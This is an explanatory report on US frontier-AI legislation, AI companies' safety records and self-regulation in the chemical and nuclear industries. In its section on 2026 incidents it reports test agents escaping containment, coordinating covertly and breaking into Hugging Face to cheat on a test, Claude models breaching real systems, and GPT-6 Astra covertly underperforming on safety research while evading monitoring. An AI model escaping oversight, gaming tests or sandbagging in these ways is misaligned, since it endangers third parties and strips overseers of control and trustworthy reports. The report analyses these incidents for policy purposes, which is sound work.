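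California's SB 53 leaves a large gap in incident reporting because it treats a loss of control over a model as reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. The Hugging Face breach in July injured nobody, so the law probably did not require OpenAI to report it on that ground. State officials keep the reports confidential, and their first public summary is not due until 2027.

CCIA's $600 billion forecast does not measure the cost of compliance. The direct cost of SB 53 is probably small for the biggest developers, which wrote safety frameworks and system cards before the law required them. This is a guess based on the law's requirements, and developers' own accounts of their compliance costs would be better evidence.

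### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. According to Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), its duties increase with the size of the developer:

- Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on it at release and tell the government about critical safety incidents.
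- A "large" developer, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, must also publish and follow a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements. An outside auditor checks every year whether it has done so.
- A "very large" developer, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, must also hire a licensed private inspector, which the bill calls an independent verification organization.

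The auditor checks whether a company has followed its own plan, while the licensed inspector judges whether the plan is good enough, a decision California's law leaves to the company.

The inspector would approve a company's precautions if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. This standard is permissive, because a model whose catastrophic risk had an expected cost of $100 billion could pass if its expected benefits were $150 billion. A private firm would also have to make a partly political judgment, since the people who benefit from a model may not be the people at risk.

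The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) includes several safeguards against inspectors who favour developers. It would bar auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other, and bar fees that depend on the findings. Inspectors would have to demonstrate their independence from the AI industry before getting a licence. They would report at least every six months to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't ask for changes before the government saw the report. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, would report every year on whether inspectors were still independent.

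An inspector also loses its licence if a model it verified turns out to lack adequate precautions, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a fix that the developer ignored. Bova and his colleagues recommend something similar. The rule gives inspectors a reason to put warnings in writing, though perhaps too many, since listing minor warnings protects them with little effort. The developer would still choose and pay its inspector, so the proposal omits the part of the Gujarat experiment that removed the fear of losing a client.

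The bill would give developers 72 hours to report a critical incident, down from 15 days in an earlier draft. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that three of the four kinds of incident in the bill require no actual harm. Losing control of a model is enough, so the July breach would probably have counted.

The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. It defines a catastrophe as a single incident, of certain kinds, that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, and the secretary could renew a final order only after a new finding. A developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court. A developer that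 defied an order could face a penalty of $10 million a day.

Under the bill, no other federal official could restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. This limit matters because administrations can already restrict models using laws written for other purposes. Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, reports that after researchers found ways around the safeguards on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, the Commerce Department told the company in June that it needed export licences for them. The bill might discourage this use of other laws, but an administration could still give a different reason for a restriction.

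Two features of the bill seem poorly designed. First, officials may raise its computing threshold but not lower it, even though Ansari's argument suggests that dangerous models may need less training in future. Allowing only increases makes sense if the worry is that routine models will soon pass 10^26 operations. Second, the inspection requirement could take effect late. If the bill became law on July 1, 2027, and officials took the full 180 days to write the rules for inspectors, very large developers might not have to hire an inspector until the end of 2028, or later if licensing was slow.

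The bill would also stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. California, New York and Illinois have already passed laws on these subjects. In November, Trahan released a summary of a revised version that would preserve stricter state laws and override only weaker ones. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, the revision would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. By the end of the month, Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and Trahan had not released the full text.

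### A power to shut models down

The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, focuses on emergencies. It covers systems that cost over $100 million in computing power to develop and earn at least $500 million a year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Operators would have to report incidents within 15 days and keep the technical ability to stop their systems. The Department of Homeland Security could issue emergency orders to slow or shut down a system, and operators that disobeyed could be fined up to $20 million a day.

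According to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the company, not officials, would carry out an emergency order, and officials would have to keep the order proportionate to the danger. They might begin by limiting access or disabling one capability. Grounds for an order include a model that sabotages a shutdown instruction or hides its abilities from monitors, and unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage.

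The lower damage threshold in Lieu and Moran's bill would let government act earlier than it could under the FRONTIER Act. They introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, but it might not cover a breach like that one. The breach began in an internal test of an unreleased model, and the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that a company doesn't offer to outsiders. A shutdown order also couldn't stop open-weight models that people run on their own computers.

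### What Anthropic asks for

Anthropic's June proposal for aviation-style rules would require outside testing and let government block a release. The evaluators could work for a public agency or for private organisations that government authorises and inspects. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that the rules would apply to developers that train models using more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Each developer would publish a risk report at least every six months. Officials would review the criteria every year and eventually replace the computing threshold with one based on what models can do, which would avoid the FRONTIER Act's one-way adjustment.

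The company's chief executive, Amodei, called for further rules on November 30. Under his proposal, companies would have to assess the risks before training a model, using it internally or releasing it, and let outside evaluators work inside them. Regulators could stop training or deployment if a model's safeguards fell short of the standard for its capabilities. Federal law would set a minimum that states could exceed, and a company that complied could still be liable for carelessness.

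The most novel idea is a speed limit, which would require a developer that has trained a much more capable model to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation, so that people have time to study it. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the regulator could extend the wait, and that Anthropic is testing a voluntary 14-day version. The shorter voluntary wait is consistent with the argument about racing, since for now Anthropic would be waiting alone.

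Andrew Yoon of the safety nonprofit CivAI called the proposed waits "too fast", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). If each generation took six months, a 90-day wait would extend the cycle to nine months at most, and probably less because researchers could keep working with older models. That would slow progress somewhat, but if AI made the rest of the cycle ten times faster, development would still accelerate greatly.

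Charlie Bullock, who co-wrote *Radical Optionality*, liked much of Amodei's essay but doubted that Anthropic would fight for it. He said the only federal bill Anthropic had supported was an industry draft from October, which would have overridden some state laws and let the government block models only when catastrophe was imminent. He suggested writing the bill that Amodei described and seeing whether Anthropic supported it, which seems a fair test.

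### Too weak, or the beginning of licensing

Disclosure alone can't stop a release. A developer could publish a frightening risk report, release the model the same day and comply fully with SB 53. Publicity might change the company's mind, and a false report might bring a fine, but the company would still make the decision. People who worry mainly about catastrophe therefore see disclosure as useful only if somebody can act on the dangers it reveals.

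Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project think audits have a deeper problem. They argue that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, so judging models one by one could let companies carry on dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval". Matt Schruers, who heads the industry group CCIA, makes a similar point. He asks lawmakers to define what an audit would measure before they require one (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

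Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would instead ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a federal agency existed to protect the public. A pause avoids the need to judge each model, but somebody would still have to decide which systems the permanent ban covered. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists some of the bill's criteria, such as the ability to speed up AI research and to keep running when someone tries to shut the system down. Inspectors would have to test for these abilities too, and current models already speed up AI research.

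Opponents of regulation worry about the opposite, that audits will turn into licensing. They can point to the FRONTIER Act, which would bar a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model unless it had a current disclosure statement on file and had paid a fee. For now this is only registration. The statement lists names, addresses, major owners and contacts, and the bill gives officials no power to reject a developer because they dislike its models. But a later Congress could add conditions to an existing filing system far more easily than it could create a new one.

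Licensing could also develop informally. If an inspector calls a company's precautions inadequate, the company's lawyers may advise against releasing the model even though no law forbids it, because a victim could use the report in court. The inspector would then nearly have a veto. That may be desirable when the inspector is right, but it would be hard to appeal, whereas a developer could challenge an emergency order before a judge.

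Anthropic first asked for disclosure rules, then for powers to block releases, and then for powers to stop training, all by November 2026. Sceptics can reasonably take this as evidence that limited rules do not stay limited. Anthropic's supporters would reply that the risks grew too. A rule that expires unless Congress renews it would give both sides some protection, if Congress could renew it on time.

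### The outlook after the midterms

Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the new House and 56 in the Senate. They can pass a bill in the House without Republican votes, but need four more votes in the Senate to reach the 60 usually needed to end debate. If Trump vetoed the bill and everyone voted, overriding him would take at least 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republicans in the House. A law that Trump opposes is therefore unlikely before his term ends. His June executive order on testing keeps assessments voluntary.

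Voters care about the subject. In one exit poll, 56% said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote, though many may have been thinking of electricity bills rather than catastrophes. Some of the bills also have Republican support. The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, and Moran, the Republican behind the Kill Switch Act, is helping to lead a new House caucus on AI safety.

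Lieu, the fourth-ranking House Democrat, wants the Kill Switch Act passed before the current Congress ends on January 3. Bills not enacted by then must be reintroduced. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote on a combined AI package in December. His disagreement with Trahan over state laws now makes the bill's future less certain. If she goes ahead without him, she may get a stronger bill through the House but find it harder to win the Republican votes it needs to become law.

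Narrower bills might be easier to pass, though they wouldn't settle the argument over inspectors. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, from opposite parties, want to let victims sue when AI agents hack them, and Trahan has a similar bill in the House. Representative Josh Gottheimer's Stop Rogue AI Act would have the government's standards institute write guidance on using agents securely. Senator Mark Warner has proposed a testing process that the institute would lead.

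At a conference on December 1, Schruers expected some movement in Congress but doubted that any law would be comprehensive. Alan Butler of the privacy group EPIC did not expect a bill to become law within a year, and Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, was not confident of one either. Fiefia's own bill would have required safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection, but it died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). He has since won a seat in that senate and plans to reintroduce the bill next session. Democrats also took full control of six more state governments in November, so the next binding rules for frontier developers may well come from the states.

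## What the companies' leaders have promised and done

Frontier developers made safety promises years before most of these rules existed, so their leaders have a record. Part of it comes from documents the companies published, and the rest depends on testimony and on accusations that the companies deny.

### The promises of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Among other things, they promised to have outsiders test their models, share information about dangers, guard model weights against theft and report publicly on what their models could do. Eight more companies signed that September and Apple followed in 2024, but xAI did not sign.

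Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked how far the 16 signatories had kept their commitments. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company rewards outsiders who find flaws in its AI systems. A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it met the indicator. Two researchers independently scored all 480 cases and agreed on about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

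The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for AI safety, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 23%, apparently because it counts Palantir as zero in one place and gives it full marks in another.)

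An action that a company did not disclose scores zero, just like one it never took. Only one of the eight commitments obliged the companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons not to describe how it guards its weights. The low average is therefore weak evidence that the weights were badly protected. Elsewhere the scoring was generous. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Companies that make no audio or images could earn full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images.

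The study mostly found that outsiders cannot tell whether the companies kept their promises, because the White House set up no way to check. It does not prove that the companies broke them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had a documented arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government. Only Google and Inflection had published enough to show that they gave their trust and safety teams real authority. A leader may have kept every promise without earning anyone's trust, since nobody outside the company could see it. The September 2026 accord improves on this a little by requiring an outside auditor.

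### More recent ratings

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers nine companies, including xAI. Seven outside reviewers graded each company on 37 indicators, using public evidence and a survey. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East give the scores behind the grades, on a scale where an A equals 4.

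| | Kept White House commitments (to end of 2024) | AI Safety Index (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | C (2.28) |
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ (2.66) |
| Google | 77% | C (2.01) |
| Meta | 67% | Fourth of nine |
| xAI | Did not sign | F (0.65) |

No company scored above a C− for "existential safety", which covers plans for keeping control of AI that could threaten humanity. The reviewers also thought that reassuring public statements from the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI did not match how their companies behaved commercially or what they asked of legislators.

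The institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI, and it organised the 2023 letter that asked for a pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several reviewers share its concerns. A less concerned panel would probably have given higher grades. The ranking of the companies is more reliable than the grades, since Wang and colleagues put the same three at the top using a different method. xAI did not answer the survey, which may have lowered its grade, but Alibaba did not answer either and still ranked higher.

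A third rating, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, measures only openness. Researchers at Stanford and other universities gave companies an average of 58 points out of 100 in 2024 and 40 in 2025, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). xAI scored 14 and IBM 95. The researchers had added criteria and companies, so it is unclear how much of the fall reflects greater secrecy. IBM's score suggests that a company can meet the standard if it wants to.

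Tests of a company's models are evidence about its competence and priorities, but weak evidence about whether its chief executive tells the truth. In December 2026 the start-up Gray Swan published tests of how often AI agents cheat to get a good score. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, compared with 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. But two of Google's Gemini 4 models were the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material they read.

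### Sam Altman and OpenAI

The accusations of dishonesty mostly concern Altman. When OpenAI's board dismissed him in November 2023, it said he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Helen Toner, then a director, later testified that the board had seen "a pattern of behavior" with no single cause, Newsday reported. The great majority of the staff signed a letter supporting his return, though many also had a financial stake in the company's survival. A law firm hired by the new board concluded in March 2024 that his conduct had not required his removal. OpenAI published only a summary of the firm's findings.

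In April 2026 *The New Yorker* published a 16,000-word investigation, *Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?*, by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. They talked to more than a hundred people and obtained memos by two former OpenAI leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the investigation's description of the memos as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Sutskever and Amodei now have their own AI companies, so these witnesses are also Altman's rivals.

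In an interview for WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Farrow said that most of the sources he and Marantz spoke to felt they could not rely on what Altman told them, even about trivial things. The two reporters found no single decisive act, but some people made more serious allegations, including that Altman had concealed financial interests and had misled directors and executives about what safety testing a product needed. Marantz said that early in 2026 Altman publicly backed Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons and surveillance while privately negotiating to take over its contract.

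The reporters also wrote that OpenAI's leaders had discussed a plan to make countries bid against one another for advanced AI. OpenAI replied that this was one of many ideas and never happened. Altman, whom they interviewed repeatedly, told them he was a people-pleaser, had had some problems with this, and had changed. Farrow did not think Altman was especially Machiavellian and was inclined to believe he was now reckoning with the consequences.

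A month later, some of the same people testified in Musk's lawsuit. Mira Murati, once OpenAI's chief technology officer, was asked whether she had thought Altman was honest by autumn 2023. After a long pause, she answered, "Not always." Musk's lawyer cited eight witnesses, including Musk, who said Altman had lied to or misled people, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. Documents also showed that Altman had billions of dollars invested in companies that did business with OpenAI.

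Altman said in his defence that there had been misunderstandings. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he said, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Asked whether he was completely trustworthy, he paused before saying "I think so", The Mendocino Voice reported. He testified that he generally withdrew from decisions where he had a conflict of interest, and OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, called him forthright about those conflicts. Joshua Achiam, another OpenAI official, said Altman had always been honest with him.

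OpenAI won Musk's lawsuit, but the verdict did not clear Altman of lying. Goldman (2026) reports in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the jury found Musk had sued too late, and that it never ruled on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. The judge agreed and dismissed the claims.

Several senior colleagues, then, stopped believing Altman and said so under oath. What he said to each of them, and whether he meant to deceive them, are still disputed. Some of the witnesses compete with him and others lost their positions when he returned, but they had worked with him in different roles and described much the same habit. That is reason enough for an outsider not to rely on his word alone. An independent inspector could have checked the allegation that matters most for safety, that he misled people about testing.

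The Midas Project accused OpenAI in a complaint of breaking California's SB 53, which OpenAI disputes. The complaint had produced no public finding by February, when the attorney general's office would not tell Fortune (2026) whether it was investigating.

### Anthropic's revised promise

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, committed the company to stop training more capable models if it could not make them safe enough. Version 3.0, from early 2026, weakened that commitment. According to the Future of Life Institute's index, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of the index's reviewers, said that companies now plan to release new systems even when they are "demonstrably unsafe". His charge is harsher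 than the index's finding, which concerns only the pledges.

Anthropic changed its policy openly, so this was not deception. The change also fits the two-company game, in which even a leader who cares about the public may hurry if rivals seem likely to. But a promise to pause regardless of what rivals do is useful only when rivals keep going. If a company drops the promise as that situation approaches, the promise was worth much less than the people who relied on it thought.

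Some critics in the AI safety community conclude that Anthropic will be untrustworthy until it changes its governance. The people who made the promise could rewrite it, and nobody outside the company could stop them. Anthropic's trustees might have stopped them, but the trustees' own powers are not secure. Defenders of the companies reply that leaders should change their minds in a field where everyone keeps learning. Both points seem right. A policy that leaders can sensibly revise is good evidence of what they intend now, but it gives little assurance of what they will do in three years.

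Jacob Coxon, who resigned in September 2026, said that the people building AI "earnestly believe" in the danger, according to Anderson Morris in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI companies to slow down development*. His complaint therefore does not support the charge that Anthropic invents dangers for publicity. Zvi notes in *AI #195* that Coxon has since pledged to donate his equity, which makes a financial motive less likely. One resignation does not show how many of the staff agree with him.

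### Google, xAI and Meta

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google, xAI, Meta and 13 other companies signed further voluntary commitments, including to publish safety frameworks and be open about risks.

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a first, rather short safety report on it about three weeks later. Google said that the early version was experimental and that it had tested the model before release. When 60 British politicians accused it that August of breaking its Seoul commitments, Google answered that it was keeping them. Whether the delay broke a promise depends on what counts as a release. People could already use the model during those three weeks, when a report would have been most useful.

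xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 and missed its own deadline in May for a revised one. In July it released Grok 4 without a safety report, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised it publicly. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. xAI published a framework and a report on Grok 4 in August.

In 2026, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team, and no procedure linking a dangerous test result to a decision about release. They could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement. They considered Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper but thought the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Musk endorsed Amodei's call for caution in September, but xAI has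 the weakest record of the five companies.

### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. It had reduced their usual safeguards for the test and meant to keep them off the internet. The agents got out, communicated through an improvised message board and broke into Hugging Face, mainly in search of ways to cheat on the test. OpenAI's own account, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and the other disclosures give this order of events:

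- In late May an OpenAI team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- On July 5, after an outage, OpenAI opened a security investigation. It fixed several weaknesses and then resumed testing.
- On July 16 Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. In Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company said that it did not know which model was responsible.
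- On July 19 OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm. The company connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day and said so publicly on July 21.
- On July 28 OpenAI (2026) added that the agents had also entered four accounts on four other services.
- On August 26 OpenAI published a full report.

OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders who handled the July 5 investigation did not know how significant the message board was. This looks like an error, since a warning existed inside the company for about six weeks before the attack and did not reach the people who needed it.

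OpenAI disclosed its part within two days of the alarm. Hugging Face had not identified OpenAI, but it had already reported the attack to the police, so silence would have been risky. Hugging Face's chief executive said "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. But the first account was incomplete. According to Fortune, the news about the other services came on the day one company, Modal Labs, was reported to have confirmed that an agent had accessed its systems.

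OpenAI also let in outside investigators, two from METR and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that one or two agents had previously been thought to be involved.

The terms of the investigation limit what it can prove about OpenAI's leaders. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, say they worked at OpenAI for six days and took no payment. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say they disclosed any important removal. They studied how the agents behaved, but not the earlier warnings, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned remedies, so nobody independent has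 reported on managers' decisions.

Then, on July 23, Anthropic began searching 141,006 of its own test runs. It found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that a misunderstanding with a testing contractor had left internet access open, although the models had been told there was none. Anthropic notified the three organisations on July 27 and published its findings on July 30.

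Anthropic considers its cases closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. This is mostly fair, since its models did not have to force their way out. But one of them recognised that its target was real and carried on. Anthropic also missed the intrusions for up to three months and looked for them only after OpenAI's announcement. To its credit, it disclosed them when it could probably have kept quiet, since the two organisations it managed to reach had noticed nothing. It disclosed another case in September.

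Meta reported a similar breakout, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents, across all the major companies, of agents acting against their developers' intentions. These incidents make it harder to blame the July attack on Altman's character in particular.

No law clearly required any of these disclosures. A California official told a hearing in August that the OpenAI attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. LawAI says it is "far from clear" that the New York or Illinois laws would have required one.

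### Pauses and admissions

OpenAI delayed some training after the July attack. Fortune reported that in August the company concluded its forthcoming Astra model might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, and paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security. From September 20 to October 1, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI lost time to these pauses while its rivals carried on. The last pause also means that the repairs made after July had not fully worked.

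In November OpenAI published *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, an unflattering report on GPT-6 Astra. The model did worse on coding tasks that OpenAI described as safety research than on matched tasks it described as capabilities research. The model did not say it was doing worse, and OpenAI's monitoring mostly missed it. OpenAI could not identify the exact cause.

Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September to embed outside evaluators and have begun to do so, though in November Zvi described OpenAI's evaluators as "somewhat embedded". Amodei wants such evaluators to work inside a company, much as some bank supervisors work alongside a bank's staff, to verify that it keeps its safety commitments and to report incidents. This would address the main complaint of Wang and colleagues, that outsiders cannot check what companies say, as long as the companies continue to allow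 the evaluators in.

### Good character or fear of regulation

A leader who feared regulation might do all of this to persuade legislators that a law was unnecessary. The timing gives that explanation some support. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that members of Congress were demanding action after the July attack. But the White House opposed binding rules throughout the period of the pauses, so the immediate threat of federal regulation was weak. State laws, lawsuits and the approaching midterms may have worried the companies more.

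Self-interest would also explain some of it. The agents had gained control of part of OpenAI's own research systems, and any company would want to fix that before continuing.

Leaders' actions are the best evidence of their character when a purely calculating leader would have avoided them. Public pauses are weak evidence because they attract praise. Anthropic's disclosure of intrusions that the victims had not noticed is better evidence, and so is OpenAI's report on Astra, since nobody outside was likely to discover the problem. Even these disclosures may benefit the companies, because a reputation for candour can help a company attract investors and influence future laws.

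In the invented example of good and bad leaders, the rule was worth having unless the chance of a good leader was above about 94%. Suppose an observer puts that chance at 70% and thinks a good leader is twice as likely as a bad one to publish a damaging fact that nobody else would have found. One such disclosure raises the chance to about 82%. Three independent disclosures raise it to about 95%, just high enough that the rule would no longer be worth having. But most of the disclosures of 2026 followed from a single attack, so they were not independent. Contrary evidence, such as the testimony about Altman, would also offset some of the increase.

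The motives are most likely mixed, and differ between companies and between people in the same company. To the extent that fear of regulation motivated the good conduct, that conduct depends on the threat remaining credible.

### Which rules would have helped

More of the failures came from competition and error than from dishonesty. California's SB 53 now covers the late and missing reports, while addressing the break-ins would mostly require rules that legislators have only proposed.

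| Failure | How well established | Likely cause | Rule that might have prevented or exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman misled OpenAI's board and colleagues | Alleged under oath; he denies intending to deceive | Dishonesty, if true | No rule would have prevented it; SB 53's protection for employees who report catastrophic dangers might have exposed false claims about safety tests |
| OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without required safeguards | Alleged; OpenAI disputes it | Competition, or an honest disagreement about wording | The FRONTIER Act's yearly outside audit |
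| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened their pledges to pause | Documented | Competition | The FRONTIER Act's minimum requirements and licensed inspectors, which would limit how weak a framework could be |
| Google published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro late | Documented; Google says the release was experimental | Probably competition | SB 53, if an experimental release counts |
| xAI missed its deadline and released Grok 4 without a report | Documented | Competition or neglect | SB 53 |
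| OpenAI missed early warnings, and its agents attacked Hugging Face | Documented, largely by OpenAI | Error, perhaps made worse by haste | Amodei's proposed risk assessment before internal use might have prevented it; the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour reports might have exposed the loss of control sooner |
| Anthropic's models broke into three organisations' systems | Documented by Anthropic | Error | Embedded evaluators might have noticed sooner; a reporting rule helps only once the company knows |

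## How self-regulation has fared in other industries

American chemical manufacturers, nuclear utilities, aircraft makers and investment banks all policed themselves in dangerous businesses before AI developers did. Government oversight of them varied, and the nuclear utilities, whose regulator could close their plants, did best.

### Chemicals: a code without penalties

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The main American trade group, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a code of conduct that every member had to adopt.

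The code listed over 100 management practices but required no specific results. A member had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but decided how much, and could arguably comply by using less office paper. Chief executives signed a self-assessment each year. One of the association's directors called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but never did in the first decade.

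*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) is the best-known test of the programme. It used the toxic emissions reports that American law requires from factories, covering 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of its size in the same line of business.

Members polluted more than comparable companies when the programme began, and then improved more slowly than non-members. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies, so their safer conclusion is that they found no sign that membership sped up improvement. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade. Progress accelerated after 1990, but mostly among non-members.

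King and Lenox think companies with poor records had the most to gain from joining the programme, because membership made them look like everyone else even if they did not do the work it required. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical company harmed the others more after a major industry crisis, and less once the industry had a self-regulatory body. So the programme seems to have protected the industry's reputation even though it did not noticeably reduce pollution.

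Its record on accidents is better. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001. They estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants (a 69% fall) using one method, but only 0.66 (about 15% from the same starting point) using another. The true effect is therefore very uncertain, but both estimates favour the programme. A plausible reason it did better on accidents than on routine emissions is that an explosion is expensive for the company that suffers it, while most of the harm from emissions falls on other people.

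From 2005 the programme required members to get certification from an outside body, a reform that critics of self-regulation usually ask for. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible change in emissions across 821 plants. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant change in accidents either. Perhaps certifiers had little to enforce, if companies still set their own targets. The September accord has the same weakness, since developers still write their own safety frameworks.

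Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that members also received fewer planned inspections from the federal workplace safety agency. That may have been a sensible use of inspectors if members had fewer accidents. But it means a voluntary programme can reduce public oversight before anyone knows whether the programme works.

### Nuclear power: peers with a regulator behind them

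The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 frightened every nuclear utility in the country. That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, the standard account, is named for the utilities' position, in which a bad accident at one could turn the public against all of them.

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies and described its inspections in 2011. Every two years, a team of about 20 people spent two weeks at each plant and graded it from 1 (the best) to 5. A third of the team were permanent staff, and the rest were on loan from the industry, including some from other utilities who came just for that inspection.

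Once a year, INPO's president gathered the chief executives of all 26 utilities in a private room and told them every plant's grade. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5, the worst grade, would trigger a shutdown, but no plant had received one since the late 1980s.

The utilities' mutual insurer, which covers damage to the plants themselves, also charged less for sites with good grades and would probably have dropped a utility that left INPO. Running INPO cost $99 million in 2010, or a little under $1 million for each of the country's 104 reactors.

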